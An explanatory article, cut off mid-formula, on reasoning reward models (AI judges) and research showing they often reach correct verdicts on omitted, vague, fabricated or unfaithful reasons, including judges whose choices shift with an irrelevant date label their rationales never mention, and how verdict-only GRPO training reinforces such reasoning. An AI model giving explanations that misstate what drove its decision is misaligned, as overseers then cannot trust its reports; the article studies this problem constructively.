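# Why reasoning reward models hallucinate or omit key facts, and the training methods meant to prevent it

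## What is a generative reward model, and what is its reasoning for?

A generative reward model, often called a *judge*, is a language model that assesses other language models' answers. It takes a prompt and one or more candidate answers, writes out its reasons (the *rationale*), and ends with a choice or a score (the *verdict*), which developers can use as the reward when they train another model. Several research groups released such judges in the spring of 2025 and reported that reasoning before the verdict made it more accurate, though a correct verdict can still rest on bad reasons.

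### Reward models with and without words

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those preferences. The reward model then replaces the annotators in training the *policy*, the model the developers want to improve. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the method from a 2017 demonstration to InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established it for following instructions.

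In mathematics and programming, a fixed rule can often check an answer, so training can do without a reward model. Most requests cannot be checked this way. The reward model must also judge text that becomes less and less like anything in its training data as the policy changes, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

The older design is the scalar reward model. Its builders take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) and fit a layer that outputs a single number. Training usually minimises

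$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $R$ the score, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Only the gap counts, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*; adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The resulting number ranks answers without explaining the ranking.

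A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts tokens. Its output is text, and a program reads the verdict off the end. (Some designs sit in between: they write a critique, and a separate layer then produces the number.) A judge can be pairwise, which means that it picks the better of two answers, or pointwise, which means that it grades each answer separately. Four models from 2025 set the pattern for judges that reason at length:

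- DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), writes its own principles for each case, criticises the answers by them and gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10.
- RM-R1, the model of Chen and colleagues, writes a weighted list of criteria or, for problems in maths and code, its own solution, and only then compares two answers.
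- RRM, the subject of *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), compares two answers after a long chain of reasoning, which it learned through reinforcement learning without any written judgments to copy.
- J1, which Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta describe in *J1* (2025), learned from 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers, with no human preference labels.

### One comparison from prompt to reward

Chen and colleagues reproduce in full a case with the prompt "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A is a bare numbered list of eleven items, starting with "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and including jaundice and vision loss. Answer B briefly describes the disease, explains seven symptoms, warns that not every patient has all of them and recommends seeing a healthcare provider.

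RM-R1 first classifies the prompt as either chat or reasoning. This prompt is classified as chat, so the judge writes a rubric that weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. For a reasoning task, its instructions would have required it to solve the problem itself and compare both answers with its own solution. The judge justifies the weights by writing that correct information is crucial in medicine. Then it quotes both answers and goes through the criteria. Under accuracy, it writes that the skin lesions and vision loss in answer A are not typical of sickle-cell disease and that answer B is more accurate. It also rates B higher on the other three criteria and ends with the verdict B.

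During the judge's own training, what follows is simple arithmetic. A program extracts the letter from the end of the judgment and compares it with the label in the preference data:

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The label here is B, so the judgment receives +1. This reward does not depend on the rubric, the quotations or the medical claims, so the judge would have received the same +1 even if vision loss were a typical symptom of the disease.

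A judge's verdicts can train a policy, but a verdict that only names the better answer must first be converted into a score. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes one way to do this. The policy writes eight answers to the same query, and RRM compares each of them with four randomly drawn rivals. The wins and losses are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess, and the ratings serve as rewards. The queries had no reference answers, yet the policy's accuracy on two difficult question sets rose steadily during training. If the goal is only to pick the best answer, a knockout tournament takes fewer comparisons, just $n-1$ for $n$ candidates. A pointwise judge such as DeepSeek-GRM needs neither method, since it already gives each answer a number.

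Researchers test judges on the same kind of pair and count how often the verdict matches the label. RewardBench holds about 3,000 pairs in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and emphasises pairs in which one answer is subtly but verifiably better. RM-Bench, with about 4,000 comparisons in chat, safety, maths and code, tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content and whether differences in style affect its verdict. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Whitehouse and colleagues use its 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the answers, and they count a verdict as correct only if it is correct with the answers in either order. None of the three benchmarks scores the rationale.

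HelpSteer3 is mainly a training set of preferences and the written reasons for them. Researchers can compare both a judge's verdict and its rationale with those in the dataset. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists one judge whose developers turned the written reasons into checklists for training.

### Why developers wanted judges that reason

One advantage of a generative reward model is that it can adapt its criteria to the prompt. A proof, a condolence letter and a question about medication call for different standards, and a judge that writes can state the standard before applying it. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested this before building their own judge. On the hard-chat part of RewardBench, the open model Gemma-2-27B chose correctly 59.1% of the time with no stated principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep those that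 had led to correct scores. GPT-4o's own accuracy changed little, with 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with the filtered set. Because the filter used the correct labels, the filtered results indicate how much good criteria could help a judge that already had them, whereas a judge working alone has to find them without the labels.

Written reasons also give developers something to inspect. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a scalar model has to combine factual accuracy, logic, safety and style into one number in a single pass. Developers can't tell from that number which criterion affected it most. A written rationale at least names a criterion and points to a passage.

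Reasoning also lets a judge use more computation on hard cases, whereas a scalar model uses about the same amount on every case. The cleanest test of whether this helps is in *Reward Reasoning Model*, which compares RRM with DirectJudge, a model that has the same starting point and training data but gives its verdict straight away. At 32 billion parameters, RRM scored 98.3% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, compared with 90.9% for DirectJudge. It did worse on hard chat (81.1% against 85.1%), and its overall lead was under one point (91.2% against 90.4%). At 7 billion parameters, RRM was more than ten points better on reasoning but almost five points worse on safety. The benefit is therefore large where there is something to work out, such as a calculation or a program, and doubtful elsewhere.

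Developers can add computation by letting the judge write more. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they raised the limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Developers can also have the judge assess the same case several times and combine the verdicts, which would be pointless with an ordinary scalar model because it returns the same number every time. DeepSeek-GRM's average over four benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sample to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with thirty-two, so most of the gain came from the first eight samples. Longer reasoning alone does not guarantee better judgments. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a general model known for long chains of reasoning, on 300 RewardBench items, and it did worse than a smaller model they had fine-tuned for judging.

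Generating reasoning takes time and money, and scalar models are not obsolete. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1 on RewardBench, ahead of the strongest RM-R1 model at 90.9. On RM-Bench, the RM-R1 model led by 83.9 to 70.9. The RM-Bench result matters more for a judge used in training, because the benchmark was built to separate substance from style, and a policy can learn style very easily.

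### How developers train a judge

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the judge learns to imitate written judgments. For RM-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, about a quarter of which were wrong, mainly on the harder chat prompts. OpenAI's o3 then received each wrong draft along with the correct verdict and wrote a new rationale leading to that verdict. This produced just under 9,000 examples. Liu and colleagues instead took most of their examples from models' own attempts. They sampled several judgments per case, discarded those with wrong scores, and dropped any case in which every attempt was right because it was too easy to teach anything.

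The second stage is reinforcement learning on verdicts, or *verdict-only training*. The judge writes its own judgments of labelled pairs (64,000 of them for RM-R1), and its reward depends only on its final choice, as in the sickle-cell case. J1 uses rewards of 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1. Because pairwise judges often change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped, one variant of J1 gives the reward only if the judge is right in both orders. This variant raised the share of JudgeBench pairs that the 8-billion-parameter J1 judged correctly in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%.

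Not every team uses both stages. J1 starts from ordinary Llama models and goes straight to reinforcement learning. RRM does too, but its starting models had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues measured how much each component adds for a 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 85.8 to 89.5. Adding instructions to write rubrics and sort prompts by type raised it to 90.8, and adding the imitation stage raised it to 91.4. Reinforcement learning alone therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement on this benchmark, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient by itself.

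All four models learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and GRPO scores each one relative to the others by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. Training then makes judgments above the average more likely and those below it less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward; GRPO uses the group's average instead.

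Suppose the judge writes seven judgments of one pair, the number Chen and colleagues used, and five reach the right verdict. Five rewards of +1 and two of −1 average 0.43. Subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct judgment a value of about +0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58, so a judgment with the rarer outcome changes the model more. If all seven verdicts agree, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that pair. To keep training stable, a cap limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty discourages it from drifting away from the version from before reinforcement learning.

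The value applies to the whole judgment. In the version Jiao and colleagues describe, every token receives the same amount, so the criteria, the quotations and each claim about the answers get equal credit or blame for the verdict.

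## What goes wrong in a judge's written reasoning, and how often?

Judges often give poor reasons for correct verdicts. On one set of human preferences, the accuracy of models released in 2025 differed by only seven percentage points, but the share of correct verdicts whose rationale failed a check against a reference explanation ranged from about 6% to 59%. The usual checks mostly detect omissions, and much less is known about how often judges fabricate facts.

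### Two judges, one verdict

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, on a request for advertisements. The user wants powerful ads for something called Tips, built on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offers three, under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. Human experts preferred B, and their comments come down to four points:

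- A never names the product, and B does.
- A uses hashtags, which the experts thought wrong for ads.
- A breaks the limit of 100 characters if the hashtags count, and B stays within it.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The last point counts against the winner.

Both models chose B. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B labels its ads as under 100 characters while A gives no count, that B's emoji make it appealing and modern, and that B separates its options more clearly. None of these matches an expert's point, so o3-mini recovered 0 of 4. The larger model wrote that A breaks the limit and never mentions Tips, and that B drops "play in advance" but meets the more important constraints. It recovered 3 of 4 points and missed only the one about hashtags.

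The character limit shows the difference best. A's first ad has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them, so a judge has to count to find the violation. o3-mini relied on B's heading instead of counting, so it would have given B the same praise even if every ad under that heading had exceeded the limit.

### Kinds of error

The main problem with o3-mini's rationale is that it omits the facts that should have decided the case, though its remarks are not plainly false.

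*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of *fabrication*. The question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours, while Answer B gives about five minutes because it divides by 3,600 where it should multiply. The open model Qwen3-8B, acting as judge, rightly chose A, but in one of its rationales it called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A for using the standard rounded speed of light. That rationale endorses a false result, which is a fabrication, and also omits the calculation error that should have decided the comparison.

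*Speculation* is a claim that can't be confirmed or refuted by checking it against the answers or the facts. The remark that emoji give an ad a modern style is close to speculation.

A rationale can also fail to support its verdict, even when each statement in it is true. The conclusion may not follow from the reasons, or the reasons may favour response A while the judge picks B. Reasons are *unfaithful* when something else produced the verdict. They may still be true, relevant and logically sound, so researchers can't detect this by reading the rationale and need experiments instead.

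Wang and colleagues sort individual reasons by seven flaws, with the model DeepSeek-R1 doing the labelling:

- **Style only:** the reason concerns format, length or tone and ignores content.
- **Generic correctness:** it calls one answer more correct without citing evidence.
- **Generic relevance:** it calls one answer more relevant without pointing to anything specific.
- **Single-sided praise:** it praises one answer without comparing it with the other.
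- **Unfalsifiable:** nobody could confirm or refute it from the two answers.
- **Non sequitur:** the conclusion does not follow from the premises.
- **Contradiction:** it conflicts with another statement in the same rationale.

These seven labels are better suited to identifying empty reasons than false ones. If a judge invents a precise error in answer A and carefully compares the two answers, its reasoning might not fit any of the labels. The labels also miss omissions, because an omitted fact leaves no sentence to label.

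In the judge that Wang and colleagues started from, 17.76% of reasons were single-sided praise. Sun and colleagues counted flaws under the same names in an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge and found only 3.6% single-sided praise, but 35.0% generic correctness and 21.5% non sequiturs. The two teams used different models and instructions, so neither set of rates describes judges in general, but the rates suggest that vague reasons are common before any special training.

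Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, the phrase usually means that a model strategically behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Their experiments do not test for that, and the weak reasons o3-mini gave are not evidence that it was hiding better ones.

### How many of the experts' reasons does a judge find?

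The scores of 0 and 3 out of 4 are single-case values of a measure that Wang and colleagues call *rationale consistency*, which requires human explanations to be split into separate points. They took 250 cases from each of HelpSteer3's four domains (code, science and engineering, multilingual tasks and general conversation) and had GPT-5 split the experts' comments. They told GPT-5 to keep concrete criticisms, merge duplicates, drop vague or conflicting remarks and add no opinions of its own. They kept only cases with three to seven points, which averaged 4.37 points each, and inspected 93 cases by hand.

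In one of these cases, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. Three evaluators commented on the two replies, and GPT-5 reduced their comments to three criticisms of the first reply: it suggests without evidence that the politician Geoffrey Howe once called himself "mesmerized", it fails to deny the user's false premise, and it digresses into metaphorical and literal meanings. GPT-5 discarded the praise for the second reply because its instructions asked only for problems. As a result, a judge gets little or no credit for correctly describing what an answer does well.

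The judge being tested then lists its own reasons in order of importance. Every judge gives the same number of reasons, for instance five, so none can score higher just by listing more. Another model, Qwen3-235B, compares this list with the human points and gives each possible match a score from 0 to 1. A reason scores 1 if it identifies the same problem with the same key evidence, and 0 if it misses the problem, contradicts the experts or stays vague. Each reason may count towards only one human point. Otherwise, a judge could get credit for several points by writing "A ignores the instructions".

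The measure is the share of human points recovered, averaged over $N$ cases:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}^{(k)}$$

Here $|H_k|$ is the number of human points in case $k$, $s_{ij}$ is the match score between human point $i$ and the judge's reason $j$, and $\pi$ is a pairing that uses each point and each reason at most once. The maximum picks the best such pairing. Match scores can be fractional. In one case, the experts objected that a dragon in a piece of fan fiction shared its name with an established character, Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the answer "has a Hinata dragon", which earned 0.25 for that point. It missed the other two points, so the case scored 0.25/3, or 8.3%.

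Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found that even the best recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. More accurate judges generally recovered more, but there were large exceptions. At similar accuracy, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash's was well below Gemini 3 Pro's. Rationale consistency also clearly separated GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which reached similar accuracy.

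A score of 0.4 means that the judge's reasons failed to match 60% of the points the experts wrote, not that 60% of its reasons are false. If the judge may give only five reasons, it can't score above 5/7 on a case where the experts made seven points, however good its reasons are. Two careful experts may also notice different things, so without knowing how much of one expert's list a second would recover, it is hard to tell how far 0.4 falls below the best score a judge could realistically get.

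The ranking of models seems to depend little on the choice of matching model or annotators. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-235B with DeepSeek-R1 as the matching model, the scores barely changed ($R^2 = 0.983$, where 1 is a perfect fit). They also gave 350 creative-writing cases to three new annotators each and built a second test from the 207 on which the annotators agreed. The models ranked in nearly the same order on this test (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place. Neither check tests whether a reason missing from the experts' list was a bad reason.

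### How often does a right verdict rest on the wrong reason?

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each rationale names the deciding factor. In the paper's example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer offers comfort and practical advice, and the other explains the role of the amygdala in anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The judge rightly prefers the comforting answer, but only because its bulleted list is easy to scan. The reference explanation gives empathy as the reason, so the rationale fails even though the verdict is correct.

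From such cases they compute *spurious correctness*, the share of right verdicts whose rationale fails, and a *fidelity score*, the share of all cases in which both verdict and rationale pass:

$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{right verdict, failed rationale}}{\text{all right verdicts}} \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{right verdict, passed rationale}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Fidelity therefore equals accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness. Qwen3-14B, a general model that Lai and colleagues used as a judge, chose correctly in 74.1% of HelpSteer3 cases, but its rationale failed the check in 40.0% of those. Its fidelity, the share of all cases with both a correct verdict and a passing rationale, was therefore 0.741 × 0.600, or about 44.5%.

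Google's Gemini-3-Pro reads the reference explanation, picks out the decisive factors and checks whether the judge's rationale includes them. The wording may differ, but a vague statement such as "A is more detailed than B" fails if the reference cites a specific error. Besides HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and PPE-Preference, another set of labelled pairs. The table gives percentages, and its first three columns refer to HelpSteer3.

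| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 66.0 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
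| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 54.0 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.5 | 34.9 | 47.2 | 19.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, not thinking | 72.8 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 27.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2 | 50.7 | 36.1 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

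The purpose-built judges did not reason more reliably than the general-purpose models. RRM-32B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts had faulty reasoning, the highest rate of any model compared, including the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The two versions of RM-R1 differ by almost 18 percentage points on this measure, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which model training starts from.

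Lai and colleagues conclude that models that think at length before answering give sounder reasons. This held for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 29.5% with thinking and 24.9% without, and it was also higher with thinking on the other two datasets. Yet its verdicts were slightly more accurate with thinking on all three. Developers therefore can't assume that thinking will improve a judge's explanations, even when its verdicts are more accurate.

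Gemini 3 Pro fails only 5.6% of the time here, although no model recovered much more than 0.4 of the experts' points in Wang and colleagues' test, which also used HelpSteer3. The two results are compatible because a rationale passes here if it captures the core of the reference explanation, even if it omits most of the secondary points that would count toward rationale consistency.

### Can a judge invent things and still score well?

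Rationale consistency counts the matching reasons a judge gives but does not penalize invented ones. A list with three matching reasons and two invented errors scores the same as one with three matching reasons and two harmless remarks. An invented claim lowers the score only if it replaces a correct reason or the evidence that reason needed to match.

Sun and colleagues showed that a score that detects one kind of error can miss another. They altered 2,000 judgments in controlled ways. One version replaced real observations with invented details but kept the conclusions, another removed the parts that supported the verdict, and another reversed the verdict but kept the reasons. They then compared three scores before and after the changes: *soundness* (whether the evidence supports the claims), *coverage* (whether the rationale deals with the important issues), and *decision support* (whether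 the reasons add up to the verdict). They counted an error as detected if the score fell by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Damage to the judgment | Detected by soundness | Detected by coverage | Detected by decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% |

Coverage is the metric most similar to rationale consistency, but it compares the rationale with issues that a model listed, not with human explanations. It also gives less credit to claims that fail a factual check, yet it missed three-quarters of the fabrications. Soundness missed about 70% of the omissions, because deleting a true statement doesn't make the remaining ones false. Omission was also the hardest error to catch with the metric suited to it, since coverage missed more than a third of the omissions.

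Lai and colleagues instruct Gemini-3-Pro to reject rationales that invent reasons as well as those that miss the decisive error. But the check records only a pass or fail, so a rate of 40.0% does not show how many rationales contained something false and how many only left something out. A developer would need that breakdown to choose a remedy.

### Is the reference explanation the right standard?

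A rationale can be valid without resembling the reference, as Sun and colleagues object. In the advertisement case, for example, the user wrote "count limit 100" without saying what to count, and the experts assumed characters. If the limit meant words, answer A complied with it, and a judge that said so would contradict the experts without obviously being wrong.

Lai and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that the problem is smaller in practice than in theory, because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro rarely fail the check, and if good judges converge on the reference reasons, those reasons must be fairly objective. This is partly convincing, since GPT-5 did not write the references. But it shows only that a capable judge can usually find the reference reason, so some of the 40% of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts that failed the check may still have rested on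 good reasons.

The quality of the references also varies. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro condensed the comments of three human experts. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference supplied only labels, so Gemini-3-Pro was told which answer had won and had to explain why. It was instructed to justify every label, using tone, brevity or formatting if the answers did not differ materially. Some references may therefore be rationalisations. A judge that found little difference between two answers could fail because it did not cite the same minor factor as the reference.

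Gemini-3-Pro thus wrote the references, graded the rationales and then came first on all three datasets. Its grades may have favoured its own style of argument, or rationales that stressed the same points as its references. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of this kind of bias. It compared twelve judges with human annotators, and in nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers by an extra 5 to 11 percentage points. However, that result concerns answers rather than rationales, and LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own answers.

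To check their grader, Gemini-3-Pro, Lai and colleagues had human annotators grade 53 rationales by Qwen3-14B against the same references. Gemini-3-Pro's grades agreed with the annotators' at an F1 score of 0.904 (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect). This is decent evidence that Gemini-3-Pro can apply a reference to another model's rationale. The check does not test the references, which the annotators had to accept, or how Gemini-3-Pro grades its own rationales.

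The order below first place is more trustworthy. GPT-5 with thinking had the second-lowest spurious correctness on all three datasets, whereas simple favouritism towards Google's models would probably have put Gemini-2.5-Pro ahead of it. Wang and colleagues face a milder version of the same problem, because GPT-5 split the human comments and was also among their top scorers. But people wrote those comments, and GPT-5 was told not to add to them.

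### Did the stated reasons produce the verdict?

Faithfulness concerns what happened inside the judge, while all the measures so far compare the rationale with something outside it. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call an explanation faithful if it reflects exactly the features of the texts that determined the ranking, and rationalised if it sounds persuasive but cites features that did not cause the decision. Nobody can list or control every feature of a text that might influence a model, so they test faithfulness indirectly, by keeping the texts fixed and changing a label that should make no difference. If the verdict or the explanation changes, the label must have had an effect.

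Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges in this way on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They labelled one text in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, but its rationales never mentioned the date. On the creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its rationales never mentioned the date either.

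On factual questions, two judges mentioned the date more often in their rationales, Gemma-3-27B in 46% of them and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Preferring the newer answer has some justification there, because a 1950 explanation of a scientific question may well be out of date. That justification hardly applies to fiction. On the creative texts, the two models mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of their rationales, yet their verdicts still shifted by about 30 points, so a developer who looked for bias by reading those rationales would have found almost nothing. All six models are old by now, and newer ones may behave differently.

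Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it, then looked for rationales that still made the old claim. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B repeated the old claim in 34.0% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 30.5%. These results come closer to a fabrication rate than the other figures, because the judge asserts something that the edit has made untrue. However, the test covers only two small models and only cases that the researchers altered on purpose. Sun and colleagues also caution that even a rationale that follows the evidence may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

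### Measurements from later in 2026

Mikhailov and colleagues released their benchmark, PRIMEAPE, in November 2026. It contains 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and human annotators wrote separate reasons for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges were older models, including GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025.

For this test the researchers used a language-inference model, which estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Claude Sonnet 4 covered the most human reasoning, with a score of 39.3%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 36.4% and agreed with human verdicts more than any other judge, but it also had the highest contradiction score, 12.5%. LLaMA-3.3-70B, whose verdicts were less accurate, had the lowest, 6.6%. Evidently, a judge that covers more of the human reasoning does not always contradict it less. The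 contradiction score should not be read as a fabrication rate, because one annotator labelled each pair and may have been mistaken, and because Mikhailov and colleagues did not validate either score against human judgment.

To examine wrong verdicts, human readers saw only the rationale, without the question or the answers, and said which answer it favoured. When the judge had chosen wrongly, they inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from 2%. These judges' rationales therefore rarely contradicted their verdicts. A wrong verdict usually came with a coherent case for it, so internal consistency gave little warning of the mistake. Comparing the rationales with human reasoning was more informative, because those for wrong verdicts covered 21–23% of the human reasoning, against 36–39% for right ones.

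Researchers have tested newer models mainly on their verdicts. *MCJudgeBench* (May 2026) asks judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether an answer meets each of several constraints in an instruction. Among models tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning improved the balance of correct verdicts across the possible labels. The benchmark does not grade the judges' rationales, and the published rates of faulty rationales still come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

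## Why does rewarding only the verdict make the reasoning worse?

Verdict-only training gives every correct verdict the same reward, whether the reasoning before it is good or bad. A judge can therefore become more accurate while its rationales get worse, and researchers measured this decline in several judges in 2026. The rationales of one smaller judge hardly changed, so verdict-only training does not always make rationales worse.

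### What the reward measures

Sun and colleagues show the problem in one line of algebra. A judge $\pi_\theta$ receives a case $\xi$ (the prompt, two answers and the rules for comparing them) and writes a rationale $r$ and a verdict $v$. If it earns 1 for the correct verdict $v^*$ and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[v = v^*]\big] = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r, v^* \mid \xi) = \pi_\theta(v^* \mid \xi)$$

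The sum runs over every rationale the judge might write before the correct verdict. Careful and careless rationales add to it in the same way, so the total is the probability $p$ of a correct verdict. With rewards of +1 and −1, the expected reward becomes $2p - 1$, which ranks judges in the same order.

For instance, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B would have received almost the same verdict-only reward on HelpSteer3, even though RRM-32B's rationales failed the check far more often.

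The rationale does still matter to the reward, because the judge writes it first and it can influence the verdict. A false statement costs the judge something if it tips the choice towards the wrong answer. But an invented error in the worse answer costs nothing, and may even make the correct verdict more likely. An omission is free too, as long as something else leads the judge to the same choice. (A proof checker has the same problem if its reward depends only on the grade, since it can list errors that don't exist and still grade the proof correctly.)

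### Eight judgments of one pair

Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of the same pair. Six reach the correct verdict, but only two of those six rest on good reasons. GRPO gives each judgment a value, called its *advantage*, that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it.

| Judgments | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, good reasons | 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
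| Correct verdict, bad reasons | 4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong verdict | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives 0.25/0.433 for a correct verdict and −0.75/0.433 for a wrong one. There is a shorter way to get these numbers, which Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use to analyse lucky guesses. With $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong outputs in a group, the advantages are

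$$\hat{A}^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+} \qquad \hat{A}^- = -\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$$

The formula uses only the two counts. Four of the six correct judgments in this group are badly reasoned, so they receive two-thirds of the reinforcement.

The formula also gives the largest advantage to a rare correct verdict. If only one of the eight verdicts were correct, its advantage would be $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. On a hard pair, that verdict may be the only one based on the decisive fact, or it may be a lucky guess, but the update is equally strong either way.

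*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the update for the whole group. For $k$ correct outputs out of $G$, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which the model would have to change to make the correct outputs more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. Training therefore moves the judge away from its wrong judgments and towards the average of its correct ones. Nothing in the expression compares one correct judgment with another.

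The fraction in front is largest, at 0.5, when half the verdicts are correct. It is 0.43 when six out of eight are correct and zero when all eight are, so the judge learns nothing from a group of eight correct verdicts, even if seven of the rationales are nonsense. Such groups become common as a judge improves. If each judgment of a pair has a 75% chance of being correct, independently of the others, all eight will be correct about 10% of the time. If the chance is 90%, all eight will be correct about 43% of the time.

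These unanimous groups do contain useful information. Sun and colleagues built about 8,000 training pairs, each with a better and a worse judgment of the same case. About 3,000 of these pairs came from groups in which every verdict was correct but the quality of the reasons differed.

### Why guessing pays in a pairwise choice

Rewarding only the final answer works better in mathematics than in judging, because a model is unlikely to reach a correct mathematical answer by accident. Even if it knows that the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, a random guess succeeds less than 5% of the time. A judge that picks between two answers at random is right half the time. Over eight comparisons, it would get six or more right about one time in seven.

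*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* splits the probability of a correct answer into two parts:

$$p = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g$$

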